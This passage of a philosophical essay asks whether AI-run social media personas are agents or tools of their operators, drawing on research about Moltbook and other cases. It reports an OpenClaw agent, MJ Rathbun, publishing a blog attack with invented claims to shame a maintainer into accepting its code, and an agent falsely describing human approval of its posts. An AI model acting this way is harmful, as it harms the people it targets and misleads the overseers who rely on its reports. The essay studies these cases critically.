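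In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object instead that Symons and Abumusab still treat agency as a property of a system, when it is a status that people grant or withhold in particular settings. Drawing on the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, they describe this as "social licensing". Their evidence includes languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can mark the doer of an action and so give clues to whom speakers regard as an agent. On this view, we should ask when people treat Rosa's account as an agent, rather than whether it is one.

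### When people see an agent

Psychologists have studied this since at least 1944, when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of simple geometric figures moving about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the viewers saw a social scene, with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. The real agents were the people who made the film, not the shapes. Later experiments found that simple patterns of movement are enough to make shapes seem alive and purposeful.

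Justin Barrett, a psychologist of religion, has suggested that we see agents so readily because missing a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a windblown bush for one does little harm. Evolution would therefore favour people who see too many agents over people who see too few. If he is right, our sense that an agent is present is only weak evidence that there is one.

The results for computers are more mixed. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues reported that people automatically applied social rules, such as politeness, to desktop computers. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Borges and Gill (2026) describe a 2023 direct replication by Heyselaar in which people no longer did this. They infer that users now need stronger cues before they respond to computers socially, though the original effect may also have been weaker than it seemed.

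A human name and informal language seem to be among the cues that still lead people to see a chatbot as humanlike. In a 2018 experiment by Araujo, some participants used a chatbot called Jamie that had an informal style, and others used one with a machine-like name and formal language. The experiment also varied how the chatbot was introduced, and each participant saw one of the four combinations. The humanlike version made people more likely to attribute human qualities to the chatbot, both when they thought about it and when they didn't, and gave them a stronger sense of social presence.

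Such cues may not change behaviour much. Blut and colleagues combined 108 independent samples, totalling 11,053 people, and found that humanlike qualities in robots and similar systems moderately increased people's intention to use them. The effect came more from seeming intelligent and useful than from rapport. Willingness to use something is also a poor measure of whether we think it acts, since people willingly use tools such as kettles without thinking that they act.

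Borges and Gill studied a case much closer to a model-run persona. Borges built an assistant called Liv, gave it a picture and a phone number, and let it take part in his WhatsApp and Signal group chats for two months. He and Gill then interviewed twelve people who had encountered it. One friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. Borges wrote that he kept telling himself Liv was a tool, but "She doesn't feel like one."

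They attribute this to six features: a name, a picture, a place in people's contacts, a personality based on the user's own, membership of group chats, and persistence over time. None of these makes the underlying model more capable. But the study had no comparison group, and its participants were the builder and members of his group chats, so it can't show which features mattered or how common such reactions are.

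For virtual influencers, the best evidence comes from what audiences write. Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan (2026), in *Real Talk, Virtual Faces*, compared 29,327 YouTube comments on three virtual influencers, including Miquela, with 40,171 comments on three human performers or groups with similar content and numbers of subscribers. They used software to label each comment by topic and sentiment:

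| Share of comments | Virtual | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss artificial identity | 18.4% | 0.5% |
| Question authenticity | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Discuss appearance | 17.0% | 15.9% |
| Negative | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Positive | 66.9% | 76.6% |

More than four-fifths of the comments on virtual influencers didn't mention that the influencers were artificial. This doesn't show that all those commenters took Miquela for an agent, because Chaudhry and colleagues measured what people talked about and didn't ask them who they thought was acting. People discuss Hamlet's indecision without mentioning that he is fictional, though they know a playwright invented him. The study also used only three pairs, so some of the differences may be due to the particular performers.

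People also differ in how they perceive chatbots and robots. Timaite and Castelle cite a study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some but not all of the people who had talked to a chatbot described it as an agent in a questionnaire afterwards. Freire and colleagues describe research by Spatola and colleagues in which people judged scenes of humans interacting with robots. Among East Asian participants, belief that objects can have spirits was associated with attributing thought to the robots but not human emotion, while the reverse was true among Western participants.

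### Does treating something as an agent make it one?

Some things are what they are because of how people treat them. A piece of paper is a banknote because people accept it as money, and a company is a legal person because the law treats it as one. If being an agent is a status like these, people could make Rosa's account an agent by treating it as one.

Timaite and Castelle warn that companies benefit when the public accepts an AI model as an agent, because some of the blame for what it does can then move from the company to the model. But if public acceptance were all it took to be an agent, the public couldn't be mistaken in accepting the model as one. Timaite and Castelle could answer that accepting it would still be unwise, since that would let the wrong people escape blame. This gives us a reason to withhold the status of agent, but it doesn't tell us whether the model did anything,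 which is one thing we would want to know before deciding whom to blame.

The capacity to act can't be granted in the same way. If it could, Heider and Simmel's shapes would have had motives for as long as the film lasted, and a reply from Rosa's account would be an action or a mere event depending on which customer read it. In the late Middle Ages, French courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children. The pigs were defendants because the courts treated them that way, but this didn't give them any understanding of the charge.

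Treating something as an agent can still help make it one, by changing what it can do. Parents talk to babies as if the babies meant things by their noises, and this is presumably part of how babies learn to mean things. Something a little like this could happen to Rosa's account. If customers kept complaining about broken promises, the owner might add a file that records each promise and have the program check it every morning. The account would then do what it said it would far more often. But the improvement would come from the file, and would be just as great if the owner had added it before anyone complained.

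## How much of what these accounts do is directed by people?

If Rosa's owner adds a file that records her promises, the owner changes what the account does without writing any of its posts. The owner could also dictate a post word for word and have the program publish it. Readers usually can't tell which has happened. The best evidence on how much people direct model-run accounts comes from Moltbook, where researchers have collected millions of posts and comments and interviewed some of the owners.

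Matt Schlicht opened the forum Moltbook in late January 2026. To join, an owner gives a program such as OpenClaw the site's instructions, and the program registers an account with a single request to the server. The owner then confirms the account by email and with a post on X. From then on, the program follows a checklist it fetches from the site. Owners can still tell their agents what to post, or post from the accounts themselves.

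### How many people were behind the agents?

Researchers at the security company Wiz got into Moltbook's database within minutes of looking (*Hacking Moltbook*). The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register agents in a loop, and a person could post as an agent with a simple request to the server. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026). Moltbook later required a small puzzle before each post, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that a person can solve the puzzle by hand, or have a language model solve it, and then post by script.

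Wiz's ratio counts registrations, and many agents registered in a loop may never have posted. *Form Without Function* found almost the opposite among accounts with public profiles. Of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, all but eight were linked to just one agent, and it concludes that there were no bot farms. That doesn't rule them out, because one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of these accounts had neither a picture nor a description, and their median number of followers was zero. So nobody knows how many people were behind the agents, and a headcount wouldn't show how much each person did.

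### Can timing reveal a human hand?

Ning Li tried to detect human direction from the timing of posts, and *When Agents Talk* cites the resulting estimate that people may influence a majority of active accounts. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. At first, Moltbook's instructions told agents to leave at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an account left to its timer would post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who prompted it now and then would make them uneven. The measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation:

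coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

Suppose an account's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The mean is 4, and the squared differences from it are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.4. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.4, about 0.63, so the score is 0.63 ÷ 4, or about 0.16. Gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5, for a score of about 1.1.

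Li called accounts that scored below 0.5 autonomous, meaning only that they ran unattended, and those above 1 human-influenced. The calculation required at least five posts, which left 9,838 accounts, fewer than one in five of the agents. Li classed 15.3% of these accounts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as mixed. The majority in Li's headline therefore refers only to agents with at least five posts.

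A low score shows little more than that the posts went out on a timer. The weather bot would score almost zero and rank among the most autonomous accounts on the site, as would an account whose owner writes a week's posts on Sunday and schedules them.

A high score is no better as evidence that a person is directing the account. Suppose an account runs without human intervention and checks the site every four hours, and its model posts with probability p at each check. Its long-run score is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if the model posts at more than three-quarters of the checks. If it posts at half of them, the score is 0.71 and the account counts as mixed.

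Scores above 1 can also have ordinary explanations. If the program runs on a laptop that is open from nine to five and posts every hour, each day has eight gaps of one hour and one of sixteen. That gives a score of about 1.8, even though a timer started every post. Moltbook also caused some unevenness. According to *Form Without Function*, Moltbook shortened the interval between checks to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days. An account that posted at every check for two days before the change and five days after it would score about 1.1.

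Other measurements confirm that irregular accounts can be automated. *Form Without Function* examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March and classed 99 as irregular, using a cut-off of 0.7. The busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is too short for a person to be typing. This analysis included comments, which Li left out, so it isn't a direct test of Li's figures.

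In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) used a test in which a few long gaps in activity don't change the result. They excluded very new accounts, accounts with repeated long silences, and accounts with fewer than ten posts and comments. Of the remaining 38,199 accounts, 30,076 (79%) passed as regular. The laptop account would pass this test, though Li's method would count it as human-influenced. The two studies also used different samples, so this isn't a replication of Li's. But since two reasonable tests classified 15% and 79% of accounts as regular, neither figure is a good estimate of how many accounts run without human direction.

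### The shutdown

Li's main check on the method was a natural experiment. After Wiz found the exposed database, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login, and Li looked at which accounts came back first. Li describes the result inconsistently. In one passage, Li writes that the timer-driven accounts resumed before the owners re-engaged, because they needed no manual reconfiguration. In another, Li writes that the irregular accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours.

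Both patterns could have occurred at different times, since regular accounts made up 47.9% over the four days from the restart, but the explanations still conflict. If Moltbook reset every login, an owner had to restore even the most regular account, so its return shows that someone was paying attention to it. The paper's dates are also inconsistent. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times given are nearly 68 hours apart, and the paper counts comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

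Li acknowledges having no accounts known to be prompted or unprompted on which to test the method, and finding almost no relation between timing and signs of human prompting in the posts' content. Li wrote the fourteen-day version, which extends an earlier ten-day one, in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### Who started the religion?

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to discover that they were conscious, start a religion and turn against humanity. Li searched for the first appearance of each of six such themes, looked at the timing of posts by the account responsible, and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

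| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share of content | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Crustafarianism, a crustacean-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human origin |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human origin |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Moltbook's instructions |
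| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

None of the six themes began with a clearly regular account, but only four of the first accounts had a timing score. Of the accounts Li could classify, 84.7% were not regular, so even if timing had nothing to do with starting a theme, the chance that none of the four would be regular is 0.847^4, or about 51%.

The falls don't settle the question either. "My human" became almost four times rarer, yet Li traces it to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". If a theme that came from the instructions can fall that far, a similar fall in Crustafarianism doesn't show that people had been prompting it. Li also thought that the religion's founding post, with its 63 vacant seats for prophets, showed signs of human humour, but a language model could easily write such a post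 whether or not someone asked for one.

People may well have started most of these themes. A single owner could have started Crustafarianism by typing "found a religion", and plenty of people would have thought of a joke like that in January. The evidence doesn't establish who wrote the themes, but it raises enough doubt that they can't be cited as proof of what unattended agents do.

Li's evidence is stronger for four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those collected in the first ten days. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and nearly all the comments with usable dates came on 5 February. Li concludes that one person ran all four by script, though the comments varied enough that several people may have run them. The four accounts' share of all comments on the site is unknown, because Li collected only about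 12% of the comments posted over the fortnight.

A high posting rate is also a sign of automation. *When Agents Talk* describes two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted 6,384 posts from one account in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, day and night. Someone presumably started these programs for a purpose, but we can't tell from the posting rate whether a person wrote the text, a model wrote it, or the program filled in a template.

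### Changing the checklist

Moltbook's staff, as well as the accounts' owners, direct what these accounts do. The staff write the instructions that agents fetch, so they can influence thousands of accounts by editing one file. *Form Without Function* used 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files to work out when six changes were made, then compared activity before and after each one. The data cover 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days.

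| Date | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limits on how often agents may comment | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Checks every 30 minutes, not every few hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 33 to 4 per agent |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion on the general board | Such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
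| 25 February | Puzzle before posting; looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | Shorter checklist, with advice against needless posting | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Some of these effects are hard to interpret. If the server enforced the limits on new agents, they would also have stopped a person posting by hand, so they can't show whether agents follow instructions. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, but all posting on the general board was falling, and their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. There was no comparison group, since every agent could fetch the same files. The puzzle was also introduced at the same time as the looser rules on following, so their effects are hard to separate.

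*Form Without Function* concludes that agents obey hard limits and ignore soft advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. The results of the March redesign don't fit this very well. Posting fell after the redesign introduced the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", which is only advice, since no server can tell why an agent is posting. The new checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the first priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. An explicit instruction to upvote raised the share of comments with upvotes only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The data cover just four days after the redesign, so the agents may have changed more later.

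Through all six changes, agents kept describing themselves as AI assistants, kept an agreeable tone, used much the same vocabulary everywhere, and rarely returned to their own threads. *Form Without Function* attributes these habits to the underlying models. If that is right, people at the companies that trained the models also influence what appears on Moltbook, though they may never have heard of a particular account. This explanation is weakest for the abandoned threads, which *Form Without Function* elsewhere attributes to the old checklist because it didn't tell agents to go back. The uniform vocabulary is also only an impression, since nobody measured it formally.

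An agent's self-description predicted very little about where or what it posted. In *Form Without Function*, 97.9% of agents never posted on a board that matched the topic of their self-description, and the self-descriptions shared only 2.3% of their vocabulary with the posts. Feng and colleagues also found a poor match in MoltNet when they compared meanings rather than words. Moltbook's instructions partly explain the mismatch between boards and interests. Every example post in them used the general board, and 63.4% of all posts went there.

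The owners' descriptions of themselves on X predicted even less. Their vocabulary overlapped with that of their agents' descriptions by only 1.9%. But this is poor evidence that the owners had no influence, because Rosa's owner, for example, might write only about football on X and still have chosen all of Rosa's opinions about lavender.

### What the owners say they do

Lai and colleagues asked owners directly, interviewing 11 and surveying 53. Almost everyone surveyed was actively involved. Fifty of the 53 had changed their agent's setup, and 35 did so at least once a week. About half had supplied material of their own, and slightly fewer had given the agent a persona.

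The owners interviewed were involved in different ways. One first gave his agent the cost of food as a topic, then added finance when he noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff". Another used his agent for promotion and didn't much care what it said, as long as it earned upvotes and nobody flagged it as spam. A third gave his agent books to discuss but no task, because he wanted to see what it would do when he wasn't involved. All three directed their agents, but only the first two had a result in mind, and none described writing the posts.

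Most owners may not be this attentive. Lai and colleagues surveyed only owners of long-running agents with unusually distinctive posts, and 53 of the 285 people they contacted gave usable answers. The 11 interviewees were all men, mostly in technology, and the researchers had told some of them beforehand that their agents stood out. Someone who set up an agent and soon forgot about it had little chance of being in the study. There were probably many such people, since *Form Without Function* found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had stopped acting before its data ended.

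Asking the agents is less reliable than asking the owners. Lai and colleagues had some owners put four questions to their agents and return the answers unedited. One agent wrote that it couldn't post replies on Moltbook or X without its owner's approval, and that this approval made its agency possible. Its owner said there was no such step; the program posted and replied every three hours without anyone's approval. The agent had described in detail human oversight that didn't exist, so an agent's claim that nobody tells it what to post deserves no more trust than this one did.

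### What posts can and can't show

Public posts are good evidence of some kinds of human influence, such as when one script posts a flood of comments or when thousands of accounts change after Moltbook rewrites its checklist. Researchers can detect these cases because the influence is sudden or affects many accounts at once and, for the checklist, because they have dated copies of the text.

A persona file that an owner wrote once and never changed leaves no such trace, because it affects every post from the first and there are no earlier posts to compare. Posts also wouldn't show that an owner had asked for a topic, corrected a draft, or approved one without reading it. Lai and colleagues note that Moltbook keeps no record of whether people drafted or edited their agents' posts. A post that a person dictated could go out later on the timer and look like all the others.

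People direct some accounts partly by preventing posts. The rules that Wilson and colleagues wrote for an account called Sentinel include "When in doubt, do not act", and bar it from posting unless it is sure that a contribution is necessary, accurate and safe. One owner whom Lai and colleagues interviewed built checks into his program that discard any draft with a stock tip or an exclamation mark in the title. According to his agent, most of its drafts never appear. Someone who studies only the published posts would miss most of that owner's influence.

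Better evidence would come from the program's logs, which can show what text reached the model before each post. We could then find out whether Rosa's post about lavender followed a message from her owner, a line in her file, a step in Moltbook's checklist or another agent's comment. We would still have to ask the owner whether they intended that post or anything like it. Researchers could also run their own accounts, dictating posts on some and leaving others alone, then check whether any test based on timing or wording can tell them apart.

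## Are personas better understood as tools of their operators?

When Rosa's owner dictates a post word for word, the account is a tool, like a megaphone. It has no ends of its own, the owner controls its output, and anything it does on purpose is really something the owner does on purpose. These three features make a reasonable test for a mere tool. A hammer has all three, but an apprentice who drives a nail on the carpenter's orders doesn't, because he has his own aims and drives the nail on purpose himself.

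Robinson classed virtual influencers with cars and houses. The car is the better comparison for Miquela because her owners control what she does, and that control is part of what they sell. Robinson points out that a group of people deliberates over everything a virtual influencer does, so there is almost no risk of an embarrassing remark, and that a brand can specify in the contract how the character's image must stay.

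The weather bot also fits the description of a tool, although it runs with nobody present. Like a lawn sprinkler on a timer, it is still under its owner's control because the owner decided in advance what it would do. An account whose drafts a person approves fits to the extent that the person reads them. An assistant fits when it carries out a goal the user chose, such as declining an invitation, but fits less well when it makes up an excuse about a sick child.

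The tool view fits Rosa's account even less well when the account runs unattended. The owner can switch it off but doesn't guide individual replies, so nobody recommended foxgloves on purpose unless the model did. A defender of the tool view can answer that nobody did, just as nobody hits a wall on purpose when a parked car rolls into it. But the car goes wherever the slope takes it, while the reply answered the customer's question and took her dog into account. A self-driving car would be a closer comparison, and people disagree about whether such a car acts.

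Part of the trouble is that "tool" can refer to many kinds of technology. *Between Puppet and Actor* (Sun and Gualeni, 2025) describes three stages of technology that the German scientist Hermann Schmidt distinguished in 1954. Tools, such as hammers and notebooks, extend a person's own abilities. Machines, such as water mills, do more by themselves but need someone to operate them. Automata regulate themselves and need people only to design, maintain and upgrade them. On this scheme, an ordinary car is a machine and Rosa's account is an automaton. Schmidt's stages classify devices by how much human attention they need, so they can't be used to determine whether anything in a device acts.

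### Using something that acts

People also use things that act. A shepherd uses a dog to move sheep, and the dog darts left on purpose to head one off. The shepherd may not have known the dog would do this, but still moves the flock on purpose. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, thinks this is the right model for AI systems such as self-driving cars. He grants that these systems are "minimal agents", meaning that, like animals and young children, they are agents but lack the capacities needed for moral responsibility. He argues that people still use them as instruments.

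Köhler's version of the tool view fits Rosa's account much better than the comparison with a car does. It is also weaker than Robinson's view, since a sheepdog is both a tool and an agent. Köhler assumes that current AI systems also act, because he holds that a system has beliefs and goals if it has internal states that function as beliefs and goals. Someone who rejects that account of the mind can still accept what he says about use.

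### Puppets and proxies

A puppet, unlike a hammer, represents someone. Sun and Gualeni quote the puppeteer Bil Baird, who defined a puppet as "an inanimate figure made to move by human effort before an audience". That describes Miquela well, except that she moves only on a screen. Thinking of her as a puppet explains why we can call her cheerful on a day when all her writers are miserable, and it also reminds us that the writers are there. Sun and Gualeni report that Luke Stark has compared language models to animated characters like Mickey Mouse, whose apparent life obscures the animators' work.

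Comparing a persona to a puppet works less well when nobody has prepared its lines. Sun and Gualeni told GPT-4 to be a girl called Lily and asked whether she could see out of a window. The model described a street with a few old trees and a squirrel, details nobody had given it. They therefore place such systems somewhere between a puppet and an actor, who interprets a role within a director's plan. They don't call the model an author, because philosophers of art traditionally take an author to produce effects deliberately and take part voluntarily. But an actor normally does both too, so their placement leaves it unclear which part of acting the model does.

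The personal assistant is more like a proxy. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, study who should decide whether people may let software operate their accounts, and they define the authority that a user would give it. The authority has four features:

- It is revocable, so the user can end it.
- It preserves identity, because the software represents the user and doesn't become a new owner of the account.
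- It is limited in scope to what the user is already allowed to do.
- It concerns the mode of use, meaning how the user exercises a right and not whether the user has it.

This explains how an assistant can exceed its authority, as it seems to do when it adds the sick child. The comparison with a car doesn't explain that, because a car can break down but can't exceed its authority.

Earlier research cited in *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) found that people's impressions of an AI system can carry over to the person using it, although some people keep the two apart. For their own study, Liu and colleagues interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about AI "clones" that would respond as a particular person would, for example by turning down invitations. They found that users tend to behave more like their clones to avoid mismatches, which is an unusual effect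 for a mere tool. However, the clones were mostly descriptions and drawings, and only some of those interviewed chatted with a working one, so the study mainly shows what people expect.

The proxy view fits the assistant better than it fits Rosa. The assistant sends email under the user's name, but Rosa's account doesn't show her owner's name, so she isn't preserving the owner's identity in the eyes of her customers. Having authority also doesn't show that something acts, since a rubber stamp with a manager's signature can bind a company without itself signing anything.

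### The voice of a company

Miquela's posts may express a decision that belongs to no single member of staff. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that organisations can be agents in their own right. Köhler sets out the three conditions they give for agency:

1. The system has states that represent how things are.
2. It has states that specify how it requires things to be.
3. It can process the two together, so that it steps in when the world doesn't match what it requires.

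A company like Dapper, with its sales reports, targets and meetings, plausibly meets these conditions. List and Pettit are known for arguing that "the company wants" is not just shorthand for what its members want. Suppose three people at Dapper must decide whether Miquela should promote a brand of trainers, and they agree that she should only if the trainers suit her and the fee is high enough.

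| | Do they suit her? | Is the fee high enough? | Should she promote them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artist | Yes | No | No |
| Manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on the two questions separately and draws the conclusion from the results, Miquela promotes the trainers, even though two of the three people think she shouldn't. She doesn't promote them if the company votes on the conclusion directly. Either rule is reasonable, so we can't work out the company's decision from its members' opinions unless we also know how it votes. This is a good reason to say that Dapper, and not just some of its staff, meant to promote the trainers.

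Even so, some posts may not be the company's. If a writer slips in a private joke that nobody else notices, the joke is the writer's own. The view also adds little in Rosa's case, because her shop has one owner. And a persona can be both a company's voice and its tool, as logos and slogans are. The view is still a better account of whose tool Miquela is.

More things may also meet List and Pettit's conditions than a defender of the tool view would like. Köhler thinks the conditions are easy to meet, and that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably meets them. It represents the state of the board, aims to win, and chooses moves accordingly. If that is enough, Rosa's account is plausibly an agent on the same grounds as Dapper. Someone who wants to count the company but not the account would have to say that a company's beliefs and aims count because its members have minds.

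### Working together

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks that we should look at the person and the system together. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, he starts from a simple robot imagined by Pettit, which wanders around a room, looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. Nyholm counts this as basic agency, the pursuit of a goal on the basis of representations. He then adds more demanding kinds:

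- Principled agency also follows rules about how to pursue the goal, as a footballer does.
- Supervised agency is principled agency under an authority who can step in.
- Responsible agency requires being able to understand criticism, and to defend or change what one does in response.

Nyholm's main example is an automated car, which he thinks has supervised agency but not responsible agency. He also asks who started the activity. A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is doing something of her own. If the parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, Nyholm says they are doing it together, even if the child does most of the work. The car is like the child with the rake, because its passengers choose the destination and other people set the rules. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*,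 a reply to Nyholm, calls this relationship "hierarchical".

This describes a closely watched account well. If Rosa's owner has her answer questions about plants, reads the replies each evening and corrects the bad ones, the owner has the parent's role. On this description, the account can contribute something without being independent.

Köhler objects that one party can supervise another without the two acting together. Two people who go for a walk together differ from two who happen to walk side by side, and he doubts that current AI has the capacities needed to act together with someone. His objection seems right even for people. A prisoner who breaks stones under guard is pursuing a goal that the guards set, and they will step in if he stops, but he and the guards aren't breaking stones together.

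Nyholm's top grade is also hard to apply to accounts run by language models, such as Rosa. He denied it to cars because a car can't discuss the reasons for what it does. A model-run account can defend its posts or apologise for them whenever someone complains, but we saw that such answers are weak evidence about why the model posted anything.

### Writing with a model

A person and a model can also produce a sentence together. Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that language models are agents, call this "midtended" agency. The term refers to the human writer's agency, not to something halfway between a tool and an agent. The writer's intention forms partly in the writer and partly in the text the model suggests along the way.

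Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the idea with a conversation at a conference. You start to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too..., and you can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and you use it. The opinion was already yours, but you needed help to express it. Predictive text can offer this kind of help many times in a paragraph. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare this to pottery in which the clay anticipates the potter's hands and starts to shape itself.

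A caption writer who accepts some of an AI system's suggestions and changes others might well find that the finished caption is what she meant, yet be unable to say which words were hers. Calling the system a second author would be misleading, but so would calling it a mere tool, because it helped form the intention she then used it to carry out.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, however, distinguish midtended work from conversational exchanges, in which one party hands the other a complete piece of text. An account whose model drafts whole posts for a person to approve is therefore conversational rather than midtended, however carefully the person reads them. Rosa's account is even further from midtended work, because it writes when there is no human intention in progress for it to join.

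### MJ Rathbun

The case of MJ Rathbun shows how much depends on what the operator did. MJ Rathbun was an account run by OpenClaw that offered improvements to open-source scientific software. In February 2026 it submitted a change to matplotlib, a graph-drawing library that people download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the project had also set the task aside for new programmers, and the code wasn't good enough.

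The account then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh. According to his own report, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the post used his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite. It speculated that he felt threatened and was protecting his "little fiefdom", accused him of prejudice, and presented invented details as fact. He thought the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code.

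The operator came forward anonymously some days later, and a follow-up on The Shamblog reproduces the operator's statement and the persona file. The default OpenClaw file describes the model as becoming someone. Rathbun's described it as important and "a scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI intimidate it, to swear when it suited and to champion free speech. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained none of the tricks people use to bypass a model's safety training, and nothing about attacking anyone.

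He can easily see how such a file could lead to the attack, and its combative lines do fit. But the file's "only real rule" begins with an instruction not to be an asshole. The file also calls for one-sentence answers where one sentence is enough, and the attack ran to 1,100 words. If the model had written a short, gracious reply instead, we could have cited the file to explain that too.

The operator described the project as a social experiment. They had told the program to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule, and blog often about its work and dealings with people on GitHub, which hosts the projects. After that they mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". When the program reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went out.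 (One clause of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the rest makes sense only if the operator left out a "not".) When the program reported that people were angry, the operator told it to "act more professional", and kept it running for six days after the attack.

The operator also switched between several models from different companies, so that no company could see everything the program was doing. We don't know which model wrote the attack. Nyholm allows that a system's makers can be its supervisors if they watch how it performs and update it. The operator's setup prevented any model company from doing that, and the operator did very little supervising either.

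### How likely is it that nobody ordered the attack?

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the program wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an AI. In the first case, he says, the operator may have written the file's combative lines, or the program may have added them, since the file included an invitation for the model to edit it. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech appeared. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two.

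Much of his evidence suggests that no human wrote the posts, but it does little to show whether the operator ordered the attack. The request, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But a program told to attack him would have worked just as fast. For the 5%, he cites an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook. This appears to be Li's figure, which depended on treating irregular timing as a sign of human influence.

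The evidence that nobody gave an order is weaker. The operator denies giving one, but is anonymous and had reasons to play down their part. According to the program's comments on GitHub, guidance came only afterwards, but when Lai and colleagues had another agent's owner question it, that agent described human approval that didn't exist. The apology and the lack of further attacks suggest that nobody was trying to cause trouble, though a troublemaker alarmed by the reaction would also have stopped. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable as one informed person's judgement, but the program's logs could change them a good deal.

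### What did the operator do?

On Davidson's account, we have to ask which descriptions of the event match something the operator intended. The answer differs across Shambaugh's three possibilities.

| What the operator might have done | Nobody ordered the attack | The operator ordered or approved it | A person posed as an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a program that blogs about its coding | On purpose | On purpose | No |
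| Published a post about the rejection | Not this one in particular, but posts of this kind | On purpose | On purpose |
| Attacked Shambaugh | Caused it, but not on purpose | On purpose | On purpose |
| Asserted that he was insecure | No | Only if they knew the post would say so | Yes |
| Left the attack online | On purpose, once they knew of it | On purpose | On purpose |

If nobody ordered the attack, the operator didn't attack Shambaugh on purpose, even if they wrote every line of the persona file. They did want the program to blog about its dealings on GitHub, and a post about the rejection was the sort of thing they had asked for. But while someone who trains a dog to bite burglars intends those bites, the operator is more like someone who keeps a bad-tempered dog and leaves the gate open. That owner may be badly at fault when the dog bites the postman, but didn't intend it to. If the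 model attacked Shambaugh on purpose, it would be doubtful that the operator attacked him at all, just as we don't usually say that an employer insulted a customer when an employee did.

The operator's account helps least with the last row. Whatever they knew beforehand, they heard about the angry reaction and could edit the blog. From then on, they knowingly kept the post up or at least let it stay up.

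Which view of personas best fits Rathbun depends on how the attack came about. If a person posed as an AI, Rathbun was simply a puppet. If the operator gave the order, Rathbun was a tool, at least in Köhler's sense, and the attack was the operator's even though a model chose the words. If nobody gave the order, it is hard to say that the operator was using the program to attack Shambaugh, because they were using it to write code and a blog. Köhler could compare the program to a sheepdog that bites a walker while working. This seems the best of the comparisons, but it works only if we treat the program as something that can act.

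The proxy view fits Rathbun poorly. Rathbun had its own accounts and complained of an injury to itself, so it didn't represent anyone else, and the instruction "respond how you want" hardly sets limits it could exceed. The operator and the program weren't much like a company either, since they had no way of reaching a decision together. The midtended view doesn't apply because the operator wasn't writing.

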